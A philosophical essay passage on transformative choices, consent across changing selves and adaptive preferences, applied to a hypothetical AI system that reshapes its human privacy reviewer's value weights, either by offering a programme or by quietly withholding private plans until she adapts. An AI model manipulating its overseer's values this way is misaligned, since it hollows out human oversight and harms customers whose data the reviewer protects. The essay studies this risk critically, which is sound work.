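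Paul's own solution is to choose based on whether one wants to discover who one will become. The couple can know whether they want to find out what parenthood is like, even though they can't know the answer in advance. They can also rationally refuse because they prefer to remain as they are, even if experts predict that they would be happier as parents. Farbod Akhlaghi goes further and argues that other people have a duty not to interfere with such choices about who to become.

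Krister Bykvist (2015) observes in a review of Paul's book that this value of discovery has to hold whether the experience itself is good or bad. It is therefore a poor guide for choosing between two changes. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that people who value discovery for its own sake have no way of ranking one discovery above another, and that someone could learn a great deal from either parenthood or war. Curiosity also seems an inadequate reason for creating a child, who has interests too.

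*Choosing to be changed* offers a different basis for such decisions. Its example is Julia, a doctor from a small English town who is considering work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a reason to go whatever the experience is like. She could also give this reason to the people her decision affects.

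Callard's alternative is aspiration, in which a person works towards a value they only partly grasp. Someone who begins to study wine can't yet taste what a connoisseur tastes and would struggle to explain the appeal. Callard calls such a person's reasons *proleptic*, meaning they are provisional and aim at a good the person hopes to appreciate properly later. These reasons make it rational to start. On this view, becoming a parent is less of a leap than it looks, because many people spend a long time thinking and learning about it first.

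Aspiration describes the wine student better than the woman offered the vampire's bite, because the student can revise her idea of the goal as she learns, or give up, and the bite allows neither. Worthwhile aspirations are also hard to tell from misguided ones at the outset. A cult recruit may have a dim sense of something wonderful that she expects to understand later. If the reviewer got her dim sense of a better way to judge from the system's sales pitch, she might be aspiring to the system's goal rather than her own.

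Chang (2015) opens with a joke in which a philosopher, offered wisdom, truth or ten million dollars, chooses wisdom and then concludes that she should have taken the money. Chang distinguishes transformations caused by an event that follows a choice, such as the birth of a child, from those caused by the choice itself. If a woman's reasons don't settle which of two careers to choose, Chang argues, she can put her will behind one, which strengthens the reasons for it. She makes herself someone for whom that career is the rational choice, and she doesn't need to predict how she will change to do so.

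Philosophers disagree about whether people can strengthen a reason by an act of will. If they could do this whenever they liked, they could justify almost any choice. Chang thinks they can do it only when their other reasons don't settle the choice, but someone who badly wants one option may be too quick to conclude that those reasons don't settle it. Chang's account also doesn't explain later changes. A woman may commit herself wholeheartedly to having a child and still not know how parenthood will change her.

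The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that people can't rationally decide whether to change their basic values, because the decision would change the values they would use to make it. In earlier work with Sidney Morgenbesser, she described "picking", as when a shopper takes one of several identical cans of soup without a reason to prefer it. People may have to pick their most basic values in a similar way. But she thought they could still act *reasonably* by making a change less abrupt and easier to reverse. For example, a couple who are unsure about marriage can live together first.

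This is sensible advice when a trial is possible and the person's standards stay much the same during it. It is less useful for parenthood, since people can't have a child on a trial basis. Small steps can also add up to a large change that nobody chose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry's example, neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor dinner afterwards transforms anyone, but a relationship of several decades does. The same can happen over the reviewer's eight-week programme. Reversible steps protect her only if she or somebody else keeps checking them against the weights she started with.

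### What a person can endorse in advance

Unlike the vampires, the system can fully describe the main result of the reviewer's programme, which is that her two weights would swap. She could rescore every plan she judged last year and list the decisions that would change. She wouldn't know what it feels like to care so little about privacy, but this matters little because her job is to protect customers. Paul's argument applies to people who choose mainly by what an outcome would be like for them. Krishnamurthy makes a similar point about people who have children for other reasons, such as keeping a dying culture alive.

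Being well informed still doesn't settle whether she should accept the programme. By her present rule, every decision that came out differently after the programme would be a mistake. The same would be true of any other change to her weights, whether the weight on privacy dropped to 0.6 or rose to 0.9. If she judges new standards only by how closely the resulting decisions match those she would make now, no change can look like an improvement.

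To endorse the programme, she needs a reason from outside the rule. She might already suspect that she is too rigid, or that her weights express her concern for customers poorly. Bloom's dialogue helps show when a person needs such a reason. The vampire asks the narrator, who dislikes jazz, whether that is a good reason to refuse a course that would teach anyone to love it. It doesn't seem to be, but the narrator also thinks it is wrong to treat people as food, and this is a good reason not to become someone who thinks it is fine. The man with the assistant could treat many new tastes in food and reading like the jazz course. The reviewer's concern for privacy is more like the objection to treating people as food, because she holds it for the sake of others.

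Some changes can't be described in advance. Suppose the system offers the reviewer a year of open-ended conversations about ethics. She can't make an informed endorsement of the values she will end up with, because neither she nor the system can predict them. She can endorse the conversations themselves, because she wants to discover where they lead or hopes to understand something better, and she can set limits on them. People do something similar when they go to university. But if she ends the year caring only about usefulness, the system can't claim that she approved of that result beforehand.

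How much she can endorse also depends on what the system knows. A system that has held similar conversations with thousands of people might predict her new weights fairly accurately. If it then presents the conversations as open-ended exploration, it is hiding a likely outcome that she could have judged. Christiano's requirement that the overseer know everything the AI system knows would oblige the system to give her the forecast and tell her how often such forecasts have been wrong.

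## Whose judgement counts, the earlier self's or the later self's?

Even with an accurate forecast, the reviewer who accepts the programme and the reviewer who finishes it may disagree about whether she should have taken it. In a famous example of this kind of disagreement, Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years (*Later selves and moral principles*, 1973). He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his later self". By middle age he has become a cynic, and he asks her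 to let him revoke the document.

Most people think that someone who has received a promise can cancel it, as long as he is of sound mind. A smoker may ask a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, and the friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. But the husband's judgement isn't clouded, so if his wife still thinks he can't release her, Parfit argues, she must believe she made her promise to somebody else, the young man she married. Her promise would then be like a promise to a dead friend to help his children, which nobody is left to cancel.

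Whether she can reasonably believe this depends on what it takes for a person to survive. On what Parfit calls the Complex View, survival consists in bodily continuity and psychological links such as memories, intentions and traits of character. There can be more or fewer of these links, so people, like nations, survive to a greater or lesser degree. On the Simple View, a future person either is the husband or is someone else, with nothing in between. Crone (2020), in *Personal identity, transformative experiences, and the future self*, separates two meanings of "identity" that such discussions often confuse. One is numerical identity, which is in question when someone wonders whether the Peter they met in the street is the Peter they went to school with. The other is a person's core personality. The wife can accept that her husband is numerically the same man and still say that she made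 her promise to a man with certain ideals. That may be enough to make giving in feel like a betrayal, but it is less clear that it justifies taking a decision about his estates away from the man who now owns them.

The example is persuasive partly because of the ideals involved. Suppose a young landowner plans to keep all his land, and makes his wife promise to hold him to this even if he later becomes a socialist. If he does become one, fewer readers will want her to keep the promise. Parfit's reasoning about promises applies equally to both cases, so anyone who treats them differently is judging the ideals, not the authority of the earlier self.

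### The case for each self

The earlier self has the better claim to give permission. When the system makes its offer, she is the only reviewer there is to ask, and it is her mind that the programme would alter. The later reviewer may be grateful for the change, but that doesn't mean she gave permission for it beforehand. A surgeon who operates without asking hasn't obtained consent just because the patient thanks him afterwards.

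The later self has to live with the result and knows from experience what the new values are like. It would also be strange if the earlier self's judgement always prevailed. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) discusses resolute choice, a theory on which a person picks the plan that looks best now and then follows it exactly. Someone who made a plan for life at eighteen would still have to follow it at sixty, and could never rationally form new preferences and act on them. Pettigrew questions why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control over later choices.

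Parfit's Complex View also gives the earlier self less power over the later self than it first seems to. The young Russian can obtain a promise from his wife, but Parfit thinks it plausible that a person who makes a promise can bind only his present self. The young man may therefore be able to hold his wife to her promise but unable to bind the landowner he becomes.

People side with the earlier self most readily in cases of temptation. In Pettigrew's example, someone wants at 1pm to spend five minutes on social media, knows that they will want thirty once they log on, and will wish at 1.31 that they had stopped at five. Their preferences at 1pm and 1.31 agree with each other and conflict with the one they have while logged on. The reviewer's weights don't return to what they were after the programme, so no later self agrees with the earlier one.

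Asking which values she would prefer to have may not settle the matter, because these second-order preferences, or preferences about her own preferences, often change along with the rest, as Pettigrew points out. She may well prefer to be someone who cares about privacy when she is at 0.7, then be relieved at 0.3 that she no longer does.

### Margo's directive

Hospitals face this conflict in practice with advance directives, documents in which people state what treatment they want if they lose the capacity to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed them using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had visited and written about. Margo enjoyed mystery novels, though her place in the book seemed to change at random, and she repeatedly painted the same picture. The student thought she was one of the happiest people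 he had known. Dworkin asks readers to suppose that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's.

Dworkin concludes that treating Margo would violate her autonomy. He distinguishes people's experiential interests in things they enjoy as they happen from their critical interests in whether their lives as a whole go well by their own convictions. A woman who prized her independence might reasonably think that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her last one still counts. Dworkin calls the right to have that view respected *precedent autonomy*.

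In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people who sign directives may know little about what dementia will be like for them, and that by the time they could learn more, they can no longer reconsider. She also doubts that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposes. And if the disease has destroyed most of the psychological links between Margo and the woman who signed, it is unclear why that woman should decide whether Margo lives. Dresser would have doctors attend to Margo as she is now, and she is evidently enjoying her days.

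Neither Dworkin nor Dresser gives the reviewer's earlier self much support. Dworkin lets the Margo who signed the directive decide because the later Margo has lost the capacity to make a new decision. If Margo had stayed competent and come to think that a life of painting and half-read novels was worth having, she could have revoked the directive. The reviewer is in that position after the programme, since she has lost no abilities and only how she weighs things has changed. Dresser favours the present person. So both would let the changed reviewer run her own life by her new values, although her decisions about customers' data are not part of her own life in this sense.

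### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often choose by predicting how they will feel later, but they can end up glad of a choice they should not have made. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she should work. That seems sound, but a fourteen-year-old could use the same reasoning to decide to have a baby. She would love the child and be glad she had it, in the sense of preferring what happened to the alternative, but she ought to wait.

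Harman traces the reasoning to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. If a person reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't be in a worse position to judge by then, she should prefer it now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because a future self with evidence at least as good as today's is a kind of expert, and it makes sense to believe now what the expert will believe. But beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change in the meantime, while what it is reasonable to prefer can change as people's attachments and characters change. The mother's love for her child makes it reasonable for her to be glad the child exists. At fourteen she doesn't have that child to love, so the later preference gives her no reason to conceive.

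Another of Harman's examples is closer to the programme. Someone who doesn't mind being lazy, and who likes to challenge authority, considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Joining would make this person tougher and more respectful of authority, and the person would come to value both changes. Harman thinks an argument for joining based on this later approval is no stronger than the fourteen-year-old's argument, though many people would count the approval in favour of joining.

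The case of the paper is different because tomorrow's gladness is a sign that working is the better choice. Harman therefore treats predicted gladness as evidence that other facts can defeat. It loses its force if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last of these could easily apply to the reviewer, who may no longer identify with her old, stricter self.

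Often a person will be glad whichever way she chooses. If the fourteen-year-old waits until her twenties, she will love a different child, Tommy, and be glad she waited. Asking which choice would make her gladder doesn't help. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely making ends meet, and whose whole family would be considerably worse off if she had a fifth child. She should stop at four, even though she would be intensely glad of a fifth child if she had one, and much less glad of having prudently stopped.

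A prediction that someone will be glad of a change looks more suspicious when another person uses it to justify making that change. Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) retells a story about an old circus clown from the Fratellini family who blessed his father on television for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Howard also discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who considers a treatment, such as shock therapy, that would replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another. The psychiatrist might say that the patient will be glad, but if asked why, he can answer only that he will have given her the treatment, which explains her approval but doesn't justify treating her.

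Rawls dismissed such approval altogether, which Howard thinks is too quick. All values have causes, and the patient may come to have good reasons of her own for her new belief. Howard proposes looking at the attitudes a person would have in every relevant future, including the one where nobody intervenes. This would be a stricter test of a system's proposal to change its overseer than a survey of satisfied participants. But it may only produce a tie, since the reviewer will probably be glad of her choice whether she takes the programme or refuses it.

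### Better off "as judged by themselves"

The same problem arises in public policy. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, such as by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains that, under this test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards under ideal conditions, with all the relevant evidence, as much time as they need and no biases. The test concerns what the person would say, so nobody has to ask them.

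The test works well for people who already know what they want. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends him text messages. Mary is a harder case. She starts by default on a cheap Bronze health insurance plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If she had started on an expensive Gold plan with better cover, she would have liked that too. Sunstein thinks planners must compare her welfare under the two plans directly. He admits that it may not be "entirely comforting" if planners pass the test by altering what people want, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. He keeps the test because it still rules some things out. If a redesigned cafeteria led an employee to choose salads and she disliked them, the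 redesign would fail.

Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, find that the test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with their lives either way. For example, asking whether couples would approve afterwards would not help a government decide whether to steer them towards parenthood. Sunstein and Paul suggest that comparing welfare directly may settle such cases, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

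A tie at least doesn't authorise anyone to act. The test has a worse fault, which is that it can approve nudging people into something they don't want if the outcome changes what they want. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers to stay child-free but knows that adopting a child would reverse this preference. The government nudges this person into adopting, and the new parent is delighted, so the nudge passes. Judging under ideal conditions doesn't help, because those conditions remove ignorance and bias but leave the person's new values in place.

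The reviewer's programme passes in the same way. The useful plan she once refused can be set against a private plan with the opposite marks, 9 for privacy and 2 for usefulness. Before the programme she scores the private plan 6.9 and the useful plan 4.1, and afterwards these scores swap. Looking back, she thinks the programme saved her from approving the wrong plan, by a margin of 2.8 points. If the system then offered her a second programme that restored her old weights, she would approve of that one afterwards too, by the same margin. A test that passes both a change and its exact reversal can't show that either was an improvement. Any change, including brainwashing, will pass if it is thorough enough to alter the person's opinion of the change itself.

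An obvious repair is to apply the test both before and after the change. This blocks the nudge towards adoption, since the child-free person would object. Pettigrew considers the repair but doesn't think it is enough. One drawback is that the earlier self can veto every change, including those almost anyone would later be grateful for. The repair also doesn't stop a reviewer who finds the programme attractive from the start. Pettigrew bases his own test on a theory of how people should choose when their values will change, which gives both the child-free self and the parent a say.

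### A weighted sum

Pettigrew developed the theory after a long time spent trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He concluded that he should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves, as he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. Each self has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much that self values it. The present self then chooses by a weighted sum of these numbers:

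U(o) = a₁u₁(o) + a₂u₂(o) + … + aₙuₙ(o)

Here *o* is an outcome, uᵢ(o) is the value that self *i* gives it, and aᵢ is the weight on that self. The weights add up to 1. If the person isn't sure what will happen, they use these totals to calculate expected values. They can treat their future values as uncertain too. For example, if 95% of new parents wished they were childless again, a prospective parent would assign a 95% chance to having a future self with that wish.

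Let *w* now stand for the weight on the reviewer's earlier self. The earlier self scores her original plan 4.1 and the later self scores it 6.9, so the weighted total is 4.1*w* + 6.9(1 − *w*), or 6.9 − 2.8*w*. With equal weights the plan scores 5.5, which is above the pass mark of 5. It fails only if *w* is more than about 0.68.

Averaging the two selves gives the same result as having one reviewer with an intermediate weight on privacy. If both selves count equally, she would judge plans as she would halfway through the programme, when her weight on privacy is 0.5. If she adopted this rule on the day she enrolled, she would pass the plan that day, before the programme had changed her.

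The formula doesn't determine *w*. Setting it at 1 gives the young Russian what he wanted, and setting it at 0 leaves everything to the later self, as the test for nudges does. Pettigrew asks whether the self who is deciding should count for more than the others. His proposal makes compromise possible, but people who disagree about which self has authority will choose different weights.

A further difficulty is that the choice affects which selves count. In Pettigrew's adoption example, the future selves who count towards the value of adopting are those who would exist if he adopted. Suppose that if the reviewer refuses the programme, her company will use the private plan, which she will go on scoring at 6.9. If she accepts, it will use the useful plan, for a total of 6.9 − 2.8*w*. Refusing is better unless her earlier self counts for nothing. Now suppose a stronger programme would cut her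 weight on privacy to 0.1. Her later self would then score the useful plan 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3, and the total for accepting would be 8.3 − 4.2*w*, which is above 6.9 whenever *w* is below one-third. The more extreme programme can therefore be worth accepting even though the milder one never is, simply because it produces a later self who scores the same plan higher.

All these sums depend on a point meaning the same to both selves. In the example it does, because both sets of weights add up to 1 and both scales run from 0 to 10. Real people's scales aren't matched in this way. If a point from the later reviewer stood for a third as much concern as a point from the earlier one, equal weights would in effect become 0.75 and 0.25, and the plan would fail with a score of 4.8.

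Paul questions this assumption in an objection reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that comparisons across such a change are hard to make. Pettigrew had already proposed a way to put the two selves' utilities on a common scale, which he calls the matching intervals solution. Roughly, one finds a difference between two outcomes that matters equally to both selves and uses it as a common unit. For the reviewer, this might be the difference between a good night's sleep and a bad one, if the programme doesn't change how she feels about sleep. Such a difference will be harder to find the more thoroughly the programme changes her values.

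Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as third parties. The sum resembles a method for combining a group's votes, but someone deciding whether to become a parent wants to know whether that future could be their own. Pettigrew does see a person as a collective, so he and Paul disagree about the starting point. Her objection is persuasive for choices about one's own life but weaker for the reviewer's work, because to the customers, the reviewer before and after the programme is much like two officials who hold the same post in turn.

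Briggs (2015) proposes an alternative based on prudence, which gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some time over those they would have had if things had gone differently, and doesn't favour present preferences over future ones. If the reviewer takes the programme, her old and new weights both count, because she has each of them at some time. The fact that she would have kept her old weights by refusing gives them no extra priority. This approach is natural for looking back on a life but harder to use beforehand, when her decision will determine which preferences become actual. It also requires some way to compare the selves' scales. According to the Stanford entry, philosophers widely agree that such comparisons are necessary to explain how future preferences can matter at all.

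## When is contentment with a preference only adaptation to circumstances?

Any rule that counts the later self's satisfaction, alone or alongside other factors, treats it as a sign that things have gone well. The political theorist Jon Elster thought it might only mean that people had stopped wanting what they couldn't have. *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of a starving fox who sees ripe grapes, can't reach them, and declares them sour. His opinion hardly justifies keeping the grapes from him, since he holds it only because he is sure he will never get them. Yet if all that matters is giving individuals what they want, he loses nothing by going without them.

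Elster calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to limited options. He was arguing with utilitarians, who would judge a society by how well it satisfies its members' wants. Oversight raises a similar question, because a system that selects the plans its overseer sees may also affect which plans the overseer comes to like.

### Unnoticed adjustment and deliberate planning

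Elster objects to how such preferences arise, not to their content. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), he says that autonomy is to desires what good judgement is to beliefs, and admits that he can't define autonomy. He lists some processes that undermine it, such as adjusting to what is possible, conforming to other people and chasing novelty. In all of them, the source of the change lies outside the person. An admirable desire can therefore lack autonomy if someone holds it only because the neighbours do.

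Some adjustments to circumstances are acceptable on this view. A Stoic who sees that something is out of reach may deliberately try to stop wanting it, which Elster calls character planning. He thinks that planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, while people like the fox lower their opinion of what they can't have, often by more than they need to. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, points out that this conjecture lacks a test and that real cases are often mixed. For example, a soldier may ask to go to the front in order to become braver, and combat may then change him in ways he can't control. An overseer who enrols in a programme to change her values is in much the same position.

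It is hard to say what makes planning different. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's work and rejects them all. The first is that only the fox's preference has a cause, but planning has causes too. The second is that planning is conscious, but people don't consciously make themselves hungry or sleepy, and there is nothing wrong with wanting food or sleep. The third is that planners shape their preferences to fit their preferences about what to prefer. However, the philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagines a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but has learned to want only obedient desires. If she suppresses her reluctance for this reason, she hardly becomes more autonomous.

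Colburn proposes that the fox's preference depends on *covert influence*, meaning that its explanation has to stay hidden from him. He can't think "I call these grapes sour only because I can't reach them" and go on sincerely calling them sour. The Stoic, by contrast, can say exactly why he gave up a desire without the desire returning.

Luc Bovens looks instead at whether the resulting preferences are coherent. In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), he argues that they are after character planning but not after sour grapes. The fox presumably still likes grapes of that sort and has turned against only this bunch. Checking for coherence would catch a reviewer who excuses leaks in one system's plans and penalises them in everyone else's, but it would miss a reviewer who had come to weigh leaks differently in every system's plans.

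### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster also offers a test, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum quotes in *Women and Human Development* (2000). If someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not to do it, then necessity can't have shaped the want. The test requires freedom to *do* otherwise, not freedom to *want* otherwise, so an observer can apply it by checking which options are open. Elster adds that wanting many things one isn't free to do is a sign of autonomy, because it shows that one's wants haven't adapted to the available options.

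Nussbaum thinks this criticism applies to too many cases. Children may want to fly like birds, and she once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people drop such ambitions as they discover their limits, without deliberately planning to, and are probably better off.

The test can also miss real adaptation. A man who lost interest in travel during ten years without a passport is free to travel once he gets one, but he may still not want to. People also adapt to what they *believe* they can have, so an overseer who doesn't know she could ask for different plans may adapt to the ones she gets, even though she is free to ask.

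Another clue is whether a preference reverses when circumstances do. Elster thinks adaptive preferences often reverse, as when someone prefers the city while living in it and the country after moving there. Preferences based on learning usually last, but Mongin notes that habits do too. A farmer who tries city life and returns happily to the country may have learned that country life suits him, or he may just be used to it.

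### Satisfied with little

The economist Amartya Sen is concerned with people who never form a desire as well as those who give one up. Nussbaum reports one of his examples, a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Among widowers, 45.6% described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concludes that satisfaction is a poor basis for social policy. The survey doesn't show why the answers differed so much. Some widows may have adapted to their circumstances and felt well, while others may not have adapted but saw no point in saying they felt ill.

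Nussbaum describes women she met in India. One of them, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest or think this was wrong, because she saw no prospect of changing it. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water didn't think their conditions were unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to. They then began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

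Their discontent rose sharply while their situation was improving. Elster makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution. People who could now imagine a fairer industrial society thought less of the one they had, and he suggests that this change made their preferences more autonomous.

The government programme also resembles the one offered to the reviewer. Outsiders chose its direction, it changed what the participants wanted, and they were glad of the change. Nussbaum knows that critics accuse feminists of brainwashing women in this way. She replies that women who have learned to read or gained clean water don't want to go back, which suggests they have learned something. But the reviewer wouldn't want to go back either, so Nussbaum's case depends mainly on her claim that people have a right to things like health and literacy, whatever they have become used to.

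### One preference, three verdicts

Nussbaum turns this claim into a rule for choosing a society's basic principles. She lists central *capabilities*, real opportunities to do or be something, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. When habit has shaped whether someone wants one of these opportunities, their preference counts only if they want it. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum never clearly explains what an adaptive preference is. Her rule can partly do without that explanation, because it sorts preferences by what they are for rather than how they arose.

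The philosopher Serene Khader also looks at how a preference affects a person's life. According to a review of her *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she thinks adaptive preferences are a problem because they fail to lead to flourishing lives, though the people who hold them may be making reasonable choices among bad options. She also considers whether someone formed the preference in bad conditions and would probably give it up after discussion and in better conditions.

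The same preference can count as adaptive under one of these definitions but not under another. Suppose the man whose AI assistant handles his diet is housebound and can eat only what it orders. Its supplier stops selling fruit and vegetables. He misses them for a month, then stops wanting them without noticing the change, and a year later says he never cared for them. He is happy with his meals, but they are damaging his health. Changing one detail at a time shows where Elster, Nussbaum and Khader would differ.

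| What happens | Elster | Nussbaum | Khader |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can't get fresh food and stops wanting it without noticing | Adaptive | His contentment doesn't count | Adaptive |
| He can't get it and deliberately trains himself not to want it | Acceptable character planning | His contentment doesn't count | Still suspect |
| A neighbour offers to bring some and he refuses | Passes the freedom test | His choice deserves respect | Still suspect |
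| He loses his taste for oysters instead, without noticing | Adaptive | No objection | No objection |

Deliberate training meets Elster's test, but it leaves the man just as badly fed. When the neighbour offers to help, the man regains the opportunity to eat well, which is what Nussbaum wants politics to secure for him. He may then refuse the food, just as a person with plenty to eat may fast. Khader would still be concerned about his health, but she would want to hear his reasons before trying to change his mind. If he loses interest in oysters because he can't have them, he is doing exactly what the fox did with the grapes, but it does him no harm.

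Elster's account is the most useful for telling whether someone has interfered with the man's preferences, and Nussbaum's and Khader's for telling whether he needs help. An overseer's consent raises both concerns. But those last two accounts require a view of what is good for people, and a system that used its own view to discount what its overseer wanted would have escaped the overseer's control.

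### Who decides that a preference is adaptive?

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. People choose careers and hobbies partly to suit their opportunities, and a preference is not irrational just because it began that way. Bruckner would distinguish good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. He concedes that this test needs more work, because people can endorse irrational preferences on reflection, and requiring them to have full information about every alternative would be too strict.

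One reply is that some adaptive preferences do involve a mistake in reasoning. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that people sometimes change the meaning of the reasons behind a new preference. The reviewer might once have called a plan private if it collected little data, and now call one private if it encrypts whatever it collects. She could then sincerely say she cares about privacy as much as ever, and still give it a weight of 0.7, while giving higher marks to plans she used to refuse.

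Other critics doubt that deprived people have adapted as often as theorists suppose. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that a woman may settle for bad conditions as the best available while still preferring better ones. If so, a theory that measures wellbeing by preferences can already explain why she is badly off. This may be true of Jayamma, who had little to gain by longing for equal pay. An overseer may likewise approve the best of five plans while wishing for a better option.

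Calling people's preferences adaptive can also be disrespectful, because it can suggest that they don't know their own minds. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion, asked about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought she had adapted, but tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and true to her identity. This suggests that people can recognise adaptation without thinking less of the person's judgement, though it doesn't show that the respondents were right.

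Nussbaum answers the charge of disrespect by quoting Jawaharlal Nehru. Nehru wrote from a British prison that Indians had developed "the mentality of a good country-house servant" and had come to see this arrangement as natural. For him, recognising this was the beginning of freedom. But he included himself in the diagnosis, and it is easier to accept one from a fellow sufferer than from a foreign expert or an AI system. Terlazzo has since proposed placing the requirements on the options a person has rather than on what they end up preferring. This lets us say that Jayamma needed better options without calling any way of life unfit for an autonomous person.

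The objection is especially serious in the case of disability. Disabled people know far more than outsiders about their own lives, which is a good reason to believe those who say they are content. But outsiders may doubt them because of that same experience, since people who live with hardship sometimes come to prefer it. If outsiders always read contentment as adaptation, nothing a disabled person says could count against their view, because they will treat unhappiness as proof that disability is bad and happiness as proof that people have got used to something bad.

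If only people with reliable preferences help decide what everyone is entitled to, disabled people may lose their say because they are content. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, responds by distinguishing preferences that are a bad guide to the person's own good from those that are only a bad guide to what society owes them. For example, a wheelchair user may have an excellent life without ever wanting to enter the town hall, but the town should still build a ramp.

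Defenders of the concept can accept this, because they need only claim that contentment sometimes results from adaptation and that other evidence can help show when.

### What an overseer's satisfaction shows

Suppose the reviewer never takes the eight-week programme, but over a year of working with the system, the weight she gives privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.5. She now approves the plan she once refused and tells her manager that the system's proposals have never been better.

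The overseer may have learned from customers who had gone without services they needed because of her refusals, and decided that she had been giving their needs too little weight. Or the system may have stopped sending her plans with high marks for privacy, and she may have grown tired of refusing the rest. She would be equally satisfied either way, and would give the same plan the same score.

To find out which happened, someone who follows Elster would need a record of both the plans the system offered and those it could have offered. If her weight began to fall soon after the private plans disappeared, she may well have adapted. Her manager could then bring those plans back for a few months. A return towards 0.7 would be good evidence of adaptation, but if her weight stayed at 0.5, either learning or habit could be the cause. On Colburn's account, it would also help to show her the record.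 If she learned from the customers, she can explain the change and stand by it. If she had only stopped hoping for private plans, learning this may be enough to reverse the change.

Whether the overseer's marks still mean the same thing needs a separate check. She could re-mark some of last year's plans without seeing her old marks. If a plan that got 2 for privacy now gets 5, and she has learned nothing new about it, she has changed what she counts as private.

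Nussbaum's approach would focus on whether the customers can still keep their information to themselves, even if neither they nor the reviewer complains. Khader's approach would require evidence about how the new decisions affect people's lives, and a conversation with the reviewer when she has time to think and better plans to choose from. Bruckner would ask for the reviewer's own considered appraisal, which is the easiest evidence to collect, but she would be giving it with her weight already at 0.5.

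Adaptation can also affect consent before a change takes place. If the system offers the eight-week programme after months of sending only leaky plans, she may welcome it because caring about privacy has become frustrating. She would agree knowingly and without threats, but partly because of a shortage the system created. The system therefore can't use her agreement to justify the programme, just as someone who hung the grapes out of reach can't defend doing so by saying that the fox dislikes them.

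An overseer's consent can still count when her options are limited, since everyone's options are. If her manager dismissed every favourable answer as adaptation, she would be in the same position as disabled people whom nobody believes when they say they are content. The manager should therefore decide, before looking at the record, what would count as evidence that the overseer had learned something rather than merely adapted.

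## Which changes preserve a person's values and which replace them?

If listening to customers led the reviewer to give privacy less weight, her manager would probably say that she had learned something. That could mean that she discovered a fact, decided what counts as private, or simply came to care less about privacy. A *value-preserving* change corrects, specifies or develops what a person already values instead of replacing it. This matters for consent because a person can judge such a change by standards that she will still hold afterward.

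### From correcting a fact to replacing a value

The simplest change corrects a factual mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. If he learned the truth, he would ask for box B instead and want the diamond just as much.

It is less clear whether a person's values change when they take in a fact they already knew. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), imagines Denny, who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. Denny knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, and if he pictured those lives more vividly, he would give it. That might be because he had finally understood the fact, or because the pictures had changed how much he cared. A film about the victim of a data leak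 could affect the reviewer either way.

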